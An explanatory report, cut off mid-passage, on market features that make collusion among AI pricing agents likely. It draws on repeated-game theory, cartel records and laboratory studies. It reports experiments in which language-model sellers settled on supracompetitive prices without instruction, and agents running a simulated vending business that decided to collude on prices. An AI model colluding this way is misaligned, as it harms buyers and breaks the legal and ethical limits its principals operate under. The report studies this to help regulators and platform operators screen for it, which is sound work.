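# Which features of agent ecosystems make collusion among AI agents likely

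## What collusion among AI agents means and how it is measured

AI agents collude when they are supposed to compete or check each other's work but instead gain jointly at the expense of the people whom that competition or checking protects. The way each agent responds to the others sustains the collusion. The subject has become a practical one because firms have begun to let software agents set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

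*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives a simple example from a simulated market in which four sellers each had a language model set their price. Every round, each model received all four prices and its own sales and profit from the last 20 rounds, along with a short note it had written the round before. Lee told the models to maximize long-run profit and said nothing about coordination or rivals' strategies. The models could not send each other messages. In 20 of these markets, all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Within 10 to 15 rounds, they typically settled on one price between 1.75 and 2.25, identical to the cent, and stayed there. The competitive price was 1.33.

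### Explicit, tacit and emergent collusion

Collusion is explicit if it rests on a communicated agreement and tacit if it doesn't. Lee's sellers could only have colluded tacitly. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) explain in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* that economists and lawyers draw the line slightly differently. Economists call collusion explicit if the firms talked to or paid each other at any stage, even only at the start. Lawyers would probably call that last case a "tacit agreement" and reserve "tacit coordination" for firms that never communicated.

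The difference matters in law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements but generally does not cover firms that only watch and react to one another. In a 2015 paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, the economist Joseph Harrington wrote that economists consider firms to be colluding when they hold mutual beliefs about strategies that keep prices up, while the law looks for the actions by which they arrived at those beliefs. Four programs that have inferred each other's habits from a price table may meet the economists' definition but leave a court few such actions to examine.

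Emergent collusion is collusion among AI agents that no person designed, instructed or intended. It can be tacit or explicit, as when two agents with a message channel agree to fix prices without their owners' knowledge. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment in which Harvard Business School researchers asked AI agents to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and maximize its profit. The researchers neither told the agents to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it, and the misconduct they recorded included decisions to collude on prices.

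### Where the agents meet

An agent ecosystem is a setting in which AI agents acting for different people or firms, called their principals, interact repeatedly under common rules.

Agent marketplaces are the most familiar kind of agent ecosystem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), employees in the company's San Francisco office let its model Claude trade their belongings for them. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with $100 each. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy and how hard to bargain. Their agents then posted listings, made offers and haggled in Slack.

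Project Deal also involved automated negotiation, in which agents arrive at a price through offers and counteroffers. Monitoring, meaning what a player can observe of its rivals' actions and how soon, tends to be poor in such negotiations, because a seller's agent may never learn what a rival privately offered the same buyer. Monitoring can be close to perfect on a marketplace with posted prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that Amazon's software interfaces let a seller retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query.

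In markets for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, software buys data, computing or model output from other software, usually paying per call. The models in Lee's experiment are sold this way. In September 2026, the list price of a million output tokens (fragments of words) was $0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, $1.20 for DeepSeek's cheapest model, $1.50 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $5.00 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These prices differ too much to suggest that sellers are matching each other, though the models also differ in quality. But the prices are public and buyers purchase repeatedly, and both conditions matter in the economics of collusion.

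### Two kinds of pricing agent

Most of the older simulations use Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error a value for each action in each situation and store these values in a table. A situation might be the pair of prices that two sellers charged last period, and an action the price to charge now. After each period, the agent adjusts one cell of the table toward the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes picks at random, less often as time goes on. With two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, the table has 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Filling it takes a long time, and at mid-range settings the agents of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods on average to settle.

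A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions. The model receives instructions in ordinary words, a history of the market and sometimes tools. The agent needs no training in the market itself, because its base model, the language model it is built on, has already learned from a vast body of text. Fish and colleagues ran their two-seller markets for only 300 periods, and prices were well above the competitive level by the end. Because a language model keeps nothing between calls, they had each agent write down its plans and insights and gave these back to it in the next period. Vendors now offer commercial versions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe vendors' blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, inventory and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to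 approve.

### The competitive price, the monopoly price and the collusion index

Whether Lee's sellers charged a high price depends on what they would have charged otherwise, so experimenters compare prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one-shot Nash equilibrium price, at which no seller can increase its profit by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' joint profit. A price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

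To compute either benchmark one needs a model of demand. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes the logit model as the standard benchmark environment in this literature. In Lee's four-seller version, which takes its parameters from Calvano and colleagues, the quantity that seller *i* sells at price *p_i* is

q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [ Σ_j exp((2 − p_j)/0.25) + 1 ]

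The sum runs over all four sellers. The 2 is the quality of each product, the 0.25 represents how different buyers consider the products to be, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller i's profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i.

With this demand curve, a seller acting alone maximizes its profit by setting a markup over cost of 0.25/(1 − q), where q is its share of buyers. Four equal sellers each have a share of 0.246, which gives a markup of 0.33 and the competitive price of 1.33. A monopolist owning all four products would lose buyers only to the option of buying nothing, so q becomes the joint share, 0.763, and the markup rises to 1.05.

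| | Competitive price | Monopoly price | All four at 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| Profit per seller | 0.0815 | 0.2011 | 0.034 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% | 93% |
| Collusion index | 0 | 1 | −0.40 |

The collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues used under the name of average profit gain, places the sellers' average profit on this scale:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

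Suppose the four sellers earn 0.16 each on average. The index is then (0.16 − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.66, so they have captured about two thirds of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring them. Raw prices cannot be compared across markets of different sizes because the competitive and monopoly prices change with the number of sellers. With two sellers instead of four, they are about 1.47 and 1.93 in this model.

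Profit falls on both sides of the monopoly price, which makes the index ambiguous. All four sellers earn 0.16 if they all charge about 1.69, and the same if they all charge about 2.38. If they raise the price further together, they lose so many buyers that the index reaches zero at about 2.71 and is negative above that. In Lee's experiment, the agents in 4 of the 20 markets where every seller ran on Gemini stayed at 3.00, the price they had all posted in the first round, and earned less than half the competitive profit. Someone who looked only at the index would think these markets were fiercely competitive. Lee therefore also reports a second index, which applies the same formula to prices.

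### Why a high price does not prove collusion

Ordinary market power can account for a good part of a high price. In the four-seller market, the competitive price is a third above cost because the products differ and some buyers will pay more for the one they like. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) distinguish this from collusion in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report to the European Commission. They explain that prices in a concentrated market can be high even when every firm is only pursuing its own profit. An experimenter can calculate how much of the price is due to market power in a simulation, but this is much harder in a live market, where costs and demand are uncertain.

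Slow learning can also keep prices above the competitive level without collusion. Bichler and colleagues tested standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most ended up near the competitive price, but those that learn only from their own profits took 100,000 to 10 million periods to get there. At one price change an hour, 100,000 periods is more than eleven years.

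Agents may also keep prices high by mistake. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning agents choosing how much to produce restricted their output, which kept prices high, and they called this collusion. Calvano and colleagues doubt that it was, because the agents restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for future profit. An agent that cannot remember a rival's move cannot punish the rival for it, so the high prices in those runs look like a failure to find the best strategy.

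Punishment matters because a seller can profit by cutting its price alone. If three of Lee's sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit for that round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08. A seller that expected no reaction would make the cut. But if the cut sends everyone back to the competitive price, the seller earns 0.12 less in every later round, and after two such rounds it has lost more than the 0.14 it gained. Whether that deters it depends on its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's.

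The usual further test is to wait until prices have settled, force one agent to cut its price, and watch whether the others cut theirs in response and whether the high price then returns. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents responded with price cuts and later returned to the high price. These economists define collusion as this kind of reward-and-punishment scheme. Fish and colleagues use a looser definition, under which learning algorithms collude if they produce supracompetitive outcomes without humans designing them to do so.

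The stricter standard is the better guide to why prices stay high, but it can miss cases that hurt buyers just as much. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes the abstract of a theoretical paper in which one seller uses a no-regret learner, a program whose average profit comes to match that of the best fixed price in hindsight. The other seller picks a pricing policy that does not react to its rival and so cannot carry a threat, yet prices can still end up near the monopoly level. Lee's sellers are harder to classify. During the first 30 rounds, a Claude agent that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round 54 percent of the time, but later it did so only 18 percent of the time. Those figures pool all the markets Claude took part in, and they come from undercuts that happened to occur rather than from forced price cuts. The prices in the opening case were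 plainly supracompetitive, but the evidence that fear of punishment kept them there is much weaker.

### Screening before and after the agents meet

The OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022) describes two types of screen that competition authorities use to decide which markets to examine more closely. A structural screen flags a market as risky before any conduct has been observed, based on features such as few sellers, high barriers to entry, similar products, visible prices and frequent dealings. A behavioral screen looks for signs of collusion in prices, bids or other conduct, such as prices that barely move when costs do or market shares that stay unusually stable. Harrington and Imhof's *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* adds abrupt breaks in the data, which may mark the start or end of a cartel.

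Structural screens, which look for market traits such as high concentration and visible prices, have a mixed reputation. In *Detecting Cartels* (2005), Harrington said he focused on behavioral methods because of his "current pessimism" about structural ones for uncovering collusion. Many markets with these traits have no cartel, so the traits are a poor way to identify suspects.

There is more reason to try to predict collusion among AI agents than among human managers. A behavioral screen needs a record of prices, and buyers have already paid those prices by the time the record exists. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within 30 rounds. But the operator of an agent marketplace can know or decide things in advance that no authority could know about human managers, including the model mix (which base models the agents run on and in what proportions), how much history each agent sees,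 and whether the agents can exchange messages. Bichler and colleagues found that the way a seller deploys a model also affects prices, so an audit of only the model and its instructions would miss part of the risk.

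## What the theory of repeated games says makes collusion possible

Most of the features on a structural screen come from the theory of repeated games. Economists model rivals as playing the same pricing game over and over, and ask when a seller earns more by keeping a high price than by undercutting it. Keeping the high price pays more only if the seller's discount factor, the weight it puts on future profits, is above a minimum. The sellers don't have to communicate for this to hold, so the theory covers tacit collusion and, at least in principle, applies to software as well as to managers.

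### The critical discount factor

Suppose that all sellers follow a simple rule: charge the collusive price as long as everyone else does, and if anyone undercuts it, charge the competitive price forever after. Let C be a seller's profit per period while the collusion lasts, D its profit in the one period in which it undercuts the others, and P its profit per period during the punishment. With a discount factor of δ, earning C in every period is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts gets D once and P from then on. It does better to keep the high price if

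C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. The numerator is the immediate gain from a price cut, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss from punishment in each later period. Ivaldi and colleagues judge most market features by whether they raise or lower this factor. A lower factor makes collusion easier because less patient sellers can sustain it.

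The formula is simplest when n sellers offer the same good at the same cost. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes the whole market and earns the entire collusive profit instead of one nth of it. Punishment lowers the price to cost, so profit falls to zero. The critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n. It does not depend on the size of the market or the shape of demand, because these change the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion.

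In Lee's four-seller market the products differ, so a cut wins only some of the rivals' customers. If three sellers hold the monopoly price of 2.05, the fourth earns most by dropping to about 1.61, which raises its profit for that period from 0.201 to 0.355. A return to the competitive price would leave it with 0.0815. The critical discount factor is therefore (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. The same calculation for other numbers of sellers gives:

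| Sellers | Critical discount factor, identical goods | Critical discount factor, Lee's demand model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A harsher punishment would lower these thresholds. If the three rivals charged only their cost of 1.00, the fourth seller could earn no more than about 0.027 a period, and the threshold would fall from 0.56 to about 0.47. But the rivals would earn nothing while punishing, and the threat deters a price cut only if they would carry it out.

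Slow detection has a larger effect. If the rivals take five periods to notice the cut, the fourth seller earns 0.355 in each of those periods before the punishment begins. The condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 0.56, so δ must be at least about 0.89.

### The checklist of market features

Ivaldi and colleagues examine the usual features, mostly in a market with two identical sellers, where the baseline critical discount factor is 0.50.

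| Feature | How it works | Effect on collusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sellers | Each has a smaller share to protect and more to take from rivals | Harder | Three sellers: 0.67 |
| Easy entry | Newcomers erode future profits whether or not anyone cheats, so a cheater has less to lose | Harder | An entrant forces the price down to cost in 20% of future periods: 0.56 |
| Rare price changes | Punishment comes later and the cheater profits for longer | Harder | Prices stay fixed for five periods: 0.87 |
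| Hidden prices | Sellers cannot tell a rival's price cut from weak demand | Usually harder | Demand vanishes in 20% of periods: 0.63 |
| Growing demand | Future profits outweigh today's gain from cheating | Easier, unless growth attracts entrants | Growth of 10% a period: 0.45 |
| Fluctuating demand | A cut pays most at a peak, when the later punishment costs relatively little | Harder | Demand randomly 20% above or below average: 0.55 |
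| Innovation | A seller that may soon lose its market has little future profit to protect | Harder | A 20% chance of a drastic innovation each period: 0.63 |
| Unequal costs | The low-cost seller gains more from a cut and has less to fear from a price war | Harder | A cost gap of a quarter of the low-cost seller's margin: 0.67 |
| Unequal capacity | The large seller can serve more new customers, and small rivals can do it less harm | Harder | One seller has twice the other's capacity: 0.67 |
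| Differentiated products | A cut wins fewer customers, but a price war also does less damage | Ambiguous | Depends on the form of competition |
| Contact in several markets | A cheater risks its profits in all of them | Easier | 0.60 instead of 0.67 in a three-seller market |
| Powerful buyers | They can bundle purchases into large, rare orders, which makes each order more tempting and delays punishment | Harder | As for rare price changes |

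In the multi-market example, two firms are alone in one market and face a third firm in another, where collusion would normally need a discount factor of at least 0.67. The two firms can keep the third colluding by giving it a larger share of the second market. They accept a smaller share themselves because a price war would also cost them their profits in the first market. A pricing agent that manages thousands of products may face the same rivals on many of them, which would make multi-market contact common in online retail.

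The direction of several effects on the list is less settled than the table suggests. The European Commission has often treated market growth as an obstacle to collusion because growing markets attract new sellers, an effect the formula leaves out by holding the number of sellers fixed. Equal capacity limits reduce both the temptation to cheat and the ability to punish cheating, so they can make collusion either easier or harder.

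Product differences also have a mixed effect. In Lee's market they help collusion by lowering the threshold for four sellers from 0.75 to 0.56. But if one product is better than the others, its seller is harder to discipline, much like a low-cost seller. Differences also make it less clear what counts as cheating. For example, Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would violate a tacit understanding to keep prices up.

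A fall in the number of sellers often makes them less similar, and these two changes have opposite effects on collusion. When a merger turns three identical firms into two, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.50. If the merger also lowers the merged firm's costs, the threshold rises again, and by the formulas of Ivaldi and colleagues it returns to 0.67 once the cost advantage equals half of the merged firm's margin. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that the European Commission saw a risk of tacit collusion almost only in markets with two roughly equal firms.

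Ivaldi and colleagues give some of these features more weight than others. They consider tacit collusion unlikely to be a serious concern if entry is easy, if firms interact only rarely, or if innovation drives the market, whatever the other features are. They rank the number and similarity of the firms next and put transparency in a third group, though they call it a key factor there.

### What machine speed changes

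For human firms, the discount factor usually reflects an interest rate. With an interest rate of R per period, δ equals 1/(1 + R), and n sellers of identical goods can sustain collusion if R is no more than 1/(n − 1). At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, up to 11 sellers can sustain collusion if they reprice once a year. The limit rises to about 3,800 sellers if they reprice daily and about 5.5 million if they reprice every minute.

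No real market has that many sellers of one good, so we can no longer use patience to tell risky markets from safe ones. At the same interest rate, a price cut in Lee's market would have to stay hidden for about six years to be profitable.

Fast repricing also weakens other items on the checklist. Any threshold below 1 is easy to reach when δ is almost 1, and some thresholds also fall because they depend on what happens within a single pricing period. If a drastic innovation arrives once a year on average and sellers reprice daily, the chance of one in any period is less than 0.3 percent, and the threshold for two sellers rises only from 0.500 to 0.501. In this calculation, frequent new models give API markets that sell model output little protection against collusion if prices can change much faster than models do.

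But an agent's patience need not match its owner's interest rate. Lee asked for long-run profit. An operator that instead asked for the highest profit in the current round would in effect set the discount factor near zero, however often prices changed. One such agent can break up collusion among patient ones. Ivaldi and colleagues consider three sellers of an identical good, two of them patient and the third less so. If the patient sellers have a discount factor of 0.8, each needs at least 20 percent of the market to keep colluding, which leaves at most 60 percent for the third. The third will keep colluding for that share only if its own discount factor is at least 0.4.

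If new sellers can enter whenever the price is high, they compete away the collusive profit, no matter how patient the existing sellers are or how quickly they interact. Entry may be easy on an agent marketplace where a seller needs little more than a listing and an off-the-shelf agent. It is harder where a seller needs a large data center, a reputation or the platform's permission.

If entry is difficult, collusion depends mainly on whether the sellers can settle on a common price and notice when one of them cuts it.

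### Secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, George Stigler (1964) made detection central to the theory. He argued that firms want to collude but often fail because cartel members secretly cut prices. Each time a firm gives a buyer a price cut, there is some risk that a rival hears of it. If this risk is 1 percent per buyer, a rival has a 63 percent chance of learning of at least one cut when 100 buyers get one, and is almost certain to learn of one when 1,000 do. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones.

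When firms cannot see each other's prices, they have to infer price cuts from customers switching sellers. Some customers switch for other reasons, so a price cut can go undetected. Stigler calculated how much business a seller could win from a rival before the rival became suspicious. With two sellers and buyers who return to their usual seller 95 percent of the time, the limit was 6.9 percent of average sales with 20 buyers and 1.5 percent with 400. If buyers returned only 80 percent of the time, the limit with 20 buyers rose to 12.6 percent.

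Governments that open sealed bids in public and name each bidder give a cartel an ideal way to detect cheating, and Stigler predicted that collusion would be most effective against such buyers. The same concern applies to an agent marketplace that publishes every completed deal with the seller's name and price. Private automated negotiation is closer to the secret discounts Stigler described, especially if a seller rarely meets the same buyer twice. A seller can also disguise a discount by changing something other than the price. In an API market, for example, it could offer free credits or a higher usage limit.

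Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that firms can sustain collusion without good monitoring, though less profitably. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete normally for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again.

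In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Weak demand alone sets off the price wars, and the firms know it. They fight anyway, because if they excused a low price once, each would have a reason to overproduce and blame demand. Repeated price wars are therefore poor evidence that a market is competitive.

Ivaldi and colleagues use a simpler version, by the economist Jean Tirole, in which two firms set prices and demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand was zero or its rival undercut it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the numbers work out as follows:

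| Chance that demand vanishes | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Share of monopoly profit the firms keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 85% |
| 30% | 4 periods | 52% |
| 40% | 8 periods | 33% |

At 50 percent or more, even a permanent price war would not deter cheating, no matter how patient the firms were. Noise can therefore rule out collusion even in markets where fast repricing would seem to guarantee it.

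### When fast reactions make collusion harder

The calculation about repricing every minute assumed perfect monitoring, meaning that every seller sees every price cut. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period between moves and a shorter delay before information arrives. With perfect monitoring, all three changes have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less possible when the interest rate is small.

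A short period contains little information about whether a firm has cheated. Suppose two colluding firms see only a noisy market price, and one cheats by overproducing. The effect on the average price is easy to see over a year, but random movements hide it over a day. Firms that react daily must therefore either ignore most cheating or start many price wars by mistake.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that sell the same good and choose quantities. The firms gain nothing from colluding if noisy information arrives continuously and reflects only their total output, and if they can respond fast enough. Payments between the firms do not change this, because the information does not reveal which of them cheated.

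In one numerical example, the interest rate is 10 percent a year and full collusion would raise profits 12.5 percent above the competitive level. Firms that can change output 100 times a year gain at most 1.5 percent. Firms that can change output only rarely also do badly, because each can cheat for a long time before the other responds. Collusion therefore works best at an intermediate speed.

If the firms judge a whole year's prices together, a firm that can act during the year will adjust to the prices it has already seen. After a run of high prices, for example, it can overproduce with little risk of failing the annual review. Both firms would benefit from a commitment to adjust production less often, but neither would want to keep it.

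In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the idea in a laboratory by varying how long players had to wait before changing their output. When price information was noisy, faster reactions no longer helped players collude.

These results do not apply to a marketplace where each seller can look up every rival's price, as in Lee's experiment, because sellers can then see any price cut. They are more relevant where agents know only their own sales or a market-wide average. Even there, some collusion can survive fast reactions if sellers occasionally receive clear evidence of a cut, such as a buyer showing them a rival's offer.

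Data on each seller's sales can also help sellers collude when prices are secret. In *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004) studied markets where firms see each other's quantities but not their prices. They found that firms in these markets cannot sustain any collusion by punishing everyone equally, but can with punishments that treat firms differently. A platform that hides negotiated prices but publishes each seller's sales may therefore still give sellers the information they need to collude.

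### When transparency hurts a cartel

Hiding prices usually makes collusion harder, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) identified an exception in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*. They point out that better information helps firms detect cheating and adapt the collusive price to market conditions, but also helps a would-be cheater choose when and how to cheat.

The last effect dominates in their main model, where each firm has a home market that it can serve more cheaply than its rivals can. The firms collude by staying out of each other's markets. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its home market, and it can set its monopoly price there without knowing anything about the other markets. More data about rivals therefore doesn't help firms detect entry or set prices, but it does help a potential raider see where demand is high and what price it has to beat. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that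 better information never lowers the critical discount factor in this model.

In their example, home firms charge 1.55 when they expect low demand and 1.95 when they expect high demand, and serving a foreign market costs a raider 1.00 per unit. A raider that does not know which price it faces does best to charge just under 1.55 everywhere, which earns it about 1.07 per market. A raider that knows the price in each market can charge just under it and earn about 1.35 per market.

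Some real cartels seem to have understood that hiding information from their members can help sustain collusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that everyone learned the total but not one another's figures. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding cartel that, when it feared defection, kept the planned winning bid secret from the designated losers, who then could not be sure of undercutting it.

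This result depends on sellers who divide a market among themselves and can easily detect intruders, so it does not show that publishing more data is generally safe in an agent marketplace. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that full transparency is best for a cartel in some standard models, including one in which firms set prices for differentiated products and demand is linear. Demand in Lee's model is not linear, but sellers there also compete for the same buyers, so the usual concern that visible prices help sellers collude is a more plausible starting point.

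### Which equilibrium the sellers reach

A market can meet every condition above and still be competitive. Charging the competitive price in every period is always an equilibrium, because no seller gains by changing its price alone. Patient sellers have many other equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) gave a general version of this result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

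In Lee's market, sellers with a discount factor close to 1 could sustain any common price between 1.33 and about 2.71 just by threatening to return to 1.33. The critical discount factor cannot be used to predict which of these prices they will choose, or whether they will collude at all. Ivaldi and colleagues accept that theory alone is not enough to determine whether collusion is taking place.

Sellers that cannot communicate need another way to form compatible expectations. A round number or an existing price may serve as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each seller to expect the others to choose it. Coordinating this way probably gets harder with more sellers or larger differences between them, but Ivaldi and colleagues note that little research supports this intuition. Green and Porter thought their own scheme of trigger prices and timed price wars was complicated enough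 that an explicit agreement was the more natural explanation for it.

Sellers can use messages to agree on a price, but each must still prefer to keep to it. This is one reason to be careful about applying the same model to every kind of collusion. Davies and Olczak argue in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* that the repeated-game model fits tacit collusion more easily than overt collusion, although people often use it to justify the same checklist of conditions for both.

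With AI agents, the choice of equilibrium may depend on factors missing from the traditional checklist, such as the base model's tendencies and the first price it tries. Lee's all-Claude markets had the same costs, demand and visible prices as the all-Gemini markets that stayed at 3.00. The threat of a return to competition should not have deterred anyone from leaving 3.00, since all four sellers would have earned more by competing.

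## What cartels and laboratory markets with human players show

Economists compared the theoretical checklist with the behavior of human sellers long before software set prices, using two main kinds of evidence. Records of real cartels show what firms did with their own money at stake, but they mostly cover cartels that were caught. In laboratory markets, an experimenter can change one feature at a time, but the players are usually students and a session lasts about an hour.

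### Cartels that came to light

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed nine samples of cartels and 19 case studies of single industries, from nineteenth-century railroads to the vitamin makers of the 1990s. Average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples, but many cartels collapsed within a year and a few lasted for decades.

Theory predicts that collusion is easier with few sellers, but the review found no simple relationship between concentration and cartels. Most of the international cartels of the 1990s were in industries with a few very large firms. But in Japanese industries with legal export cartels, the four largest firms held an average of 59.5 percent of the market, slightly less than the 62.7 percent for Japanese manufacturing as a whole. In Richard Posner's sample of American cases, 64 percent of the cartels with more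 than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 percent of the smaller ones. Only 28 of his cartels had more than ten members, so the difference may be due to chance, but the sample doesn't support the idea that large cartels soon fall apart.

In the 1990s cartel cases, an industry association or a government played a key role whenever more than about half a dozen firms took part. Associations often collected and circulated the figures that members needed to check on each other.

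Several other items on the checklist did better in the review:

| Feature | What Levenstein and Suslow found |
|---|---|
| Easy entry | One of the two most frequent causes of failure, along with disputes over the terms of the agreement |
| Sellers outside the cartel | Cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market |
| Unstable demand | Usually shortened a cartel's life, though well-organized cartels survived ordinary business cycles |
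| Large buyers | One statistical test found shorter lives, but the citric acid cartel sold to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble |
| Good monitoring | Most of the case-study cartels that sold through a joint agency were among the more successful |

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. They estimated how various features changed a cartel's risk of ending in a given year, and separated the cartels that antitrust authorities ended from those that collapsed without their intervention.

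Market interest rates had no detectable effect on otherwise stable cartels, but a cartel was more likely to break up when a member was close to bankruptcy. Patience therefore mattered, as the theory predicts, but it depended more on the financial condition of individual firms than on interest rates.

A third of the cartels had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short. Usually, a firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy output from those that had sold less. Cartels with such rules were significantly less likely to break up. Nearly all the cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but only 19 percent carried it out, and those that did were more likely to collapse. This is hard to reconcile with Green and Porter's model, in which occasional price wars keep a cartel alive. But cartels already in trouble probably have more reason to punish, so the retaliation may not have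 caused the collapses.

### The cartels nobody sees

Almost 80 percent of the 81 cartels ended with antitrust intervention, so the sample consists largely of cartels that authorities could find, which may differ from those they missed. Suppose that cartels form equally often in concentrated and fragmented industries, but that those in fragmented industries have more members and are twice as likely to be discovered. Fragmented industries will then supply two thirds of the known cases, and anyone who builds a screen from those cases will wrongly treat a large number of sellers as a warning sign.

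Leniency programs, which reduce or waive penalties for a firm that confesses, can distort the sample further. While under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the authorities about its methionine cartel. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because Monsanto had refused to join. Levenstein and Suslow point out that Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

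Tacit collusion does not appear in these samples. Two or three sellers may keep prices high without an agreement, which leaves nothing to prosecute, so their industry counts as free of cartels. Causation can also run the other way, because high prices let more firms survive, which makes a successful cartel's industry less concentrated.

Even the methods that cartels use are hard to evaluate, because cartels choose them. Zhou studied 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission and found no significant relationship between how long a cartel lasted and whether its members exchanged private information and made transfers based on it. After correcting for the fact that cartels choose whether to do this, Zhou found evidence consistent with the theory that the practice makes cartels last longer.

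### Industries where price-fixing was legal

Evidence from Britain in the 1950s avoids much of the selection problem. British firms could legally fix prices, although no court would enforce their agreements. A 1956 law required firms to register these agreements and defend them before a new court. Since nobody knew how the court would rule, most firms registered their agreements instead of hiding them. The court struck down the first agreements in 1959, and firms then abandoned nearly all the rest.

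*In Which Industries Is Collusion More Likely?* (Symeonidis, 1999) used the register and other records to classify 71 manufacturing industries as collusive and 80 as competitive, leaving out ambiguous cases.

Collusion was more common in industries that needed a lot of capital. Symeonidis suggests that expensive plants discourage new firms from entering, which protects the collusive profit and keeps the same competitors in place. Collusion was less common in industries that advertised heavily. Only 9 of the 40 industries that spent at least 1 percent of sales on advertising were collusive, compared with 62 of the other 111, perhaps because differences between brands make it harder to agree on prices. Moderate growth favored collusion more than stagnation or very fast growth did, which fits the idea that growing profits help sustain collusion until they attract new firms.

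The five largest firms held 61 percent of sales in the average collusive industry and 52 percent in the average competitive one. Concentration looked like a strong predictor of collusion when Symeonidis left out capital intensity, but it no longer clearly predicted collusion once he included it. Some of the apparent effect of having few sellers may therefore come from the difficulty of entering capital-intensive industries.

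In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow cite Symeonidis for the finding that collusion is most common at intermediate levels of concentration. His simpler estimates have this pattern, but it mostly loses statistical significance when he allows for a possible effect of collusion on concentration. In the abstract of the published version, Symeonidis (2003) reports no clear link between concentration and collusion.

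These firms could meet openly, often through a trade association, so the number of sellers may have mattered less than it would among sellers who cannot talk. Weak evidence for this comes from ten more industries where, according to reports based largely on buyers' complaints, firms may have colluded without registering an agreement. The five largest firms in these industries held 65 percent of sales on average, more than in either of the other groups. This is what one would expect if firms in concentrated industries have less need of a formal agreement.

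### What talking adds

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, examined the same possibility in the laboratory. They put 180 participants into markets of two, four or six sellers. In each round, every seller chose how much to produce at a cost of 1 per unit, and all sellers received the same price per unit, 100 minus the total output. Each group stayed together for 24 rounds and saw every member's output after each round. In half the markets, sellers could also exchange typed messages and make non-binding promises for a minute before the first round and for 30 seconds before each later one.

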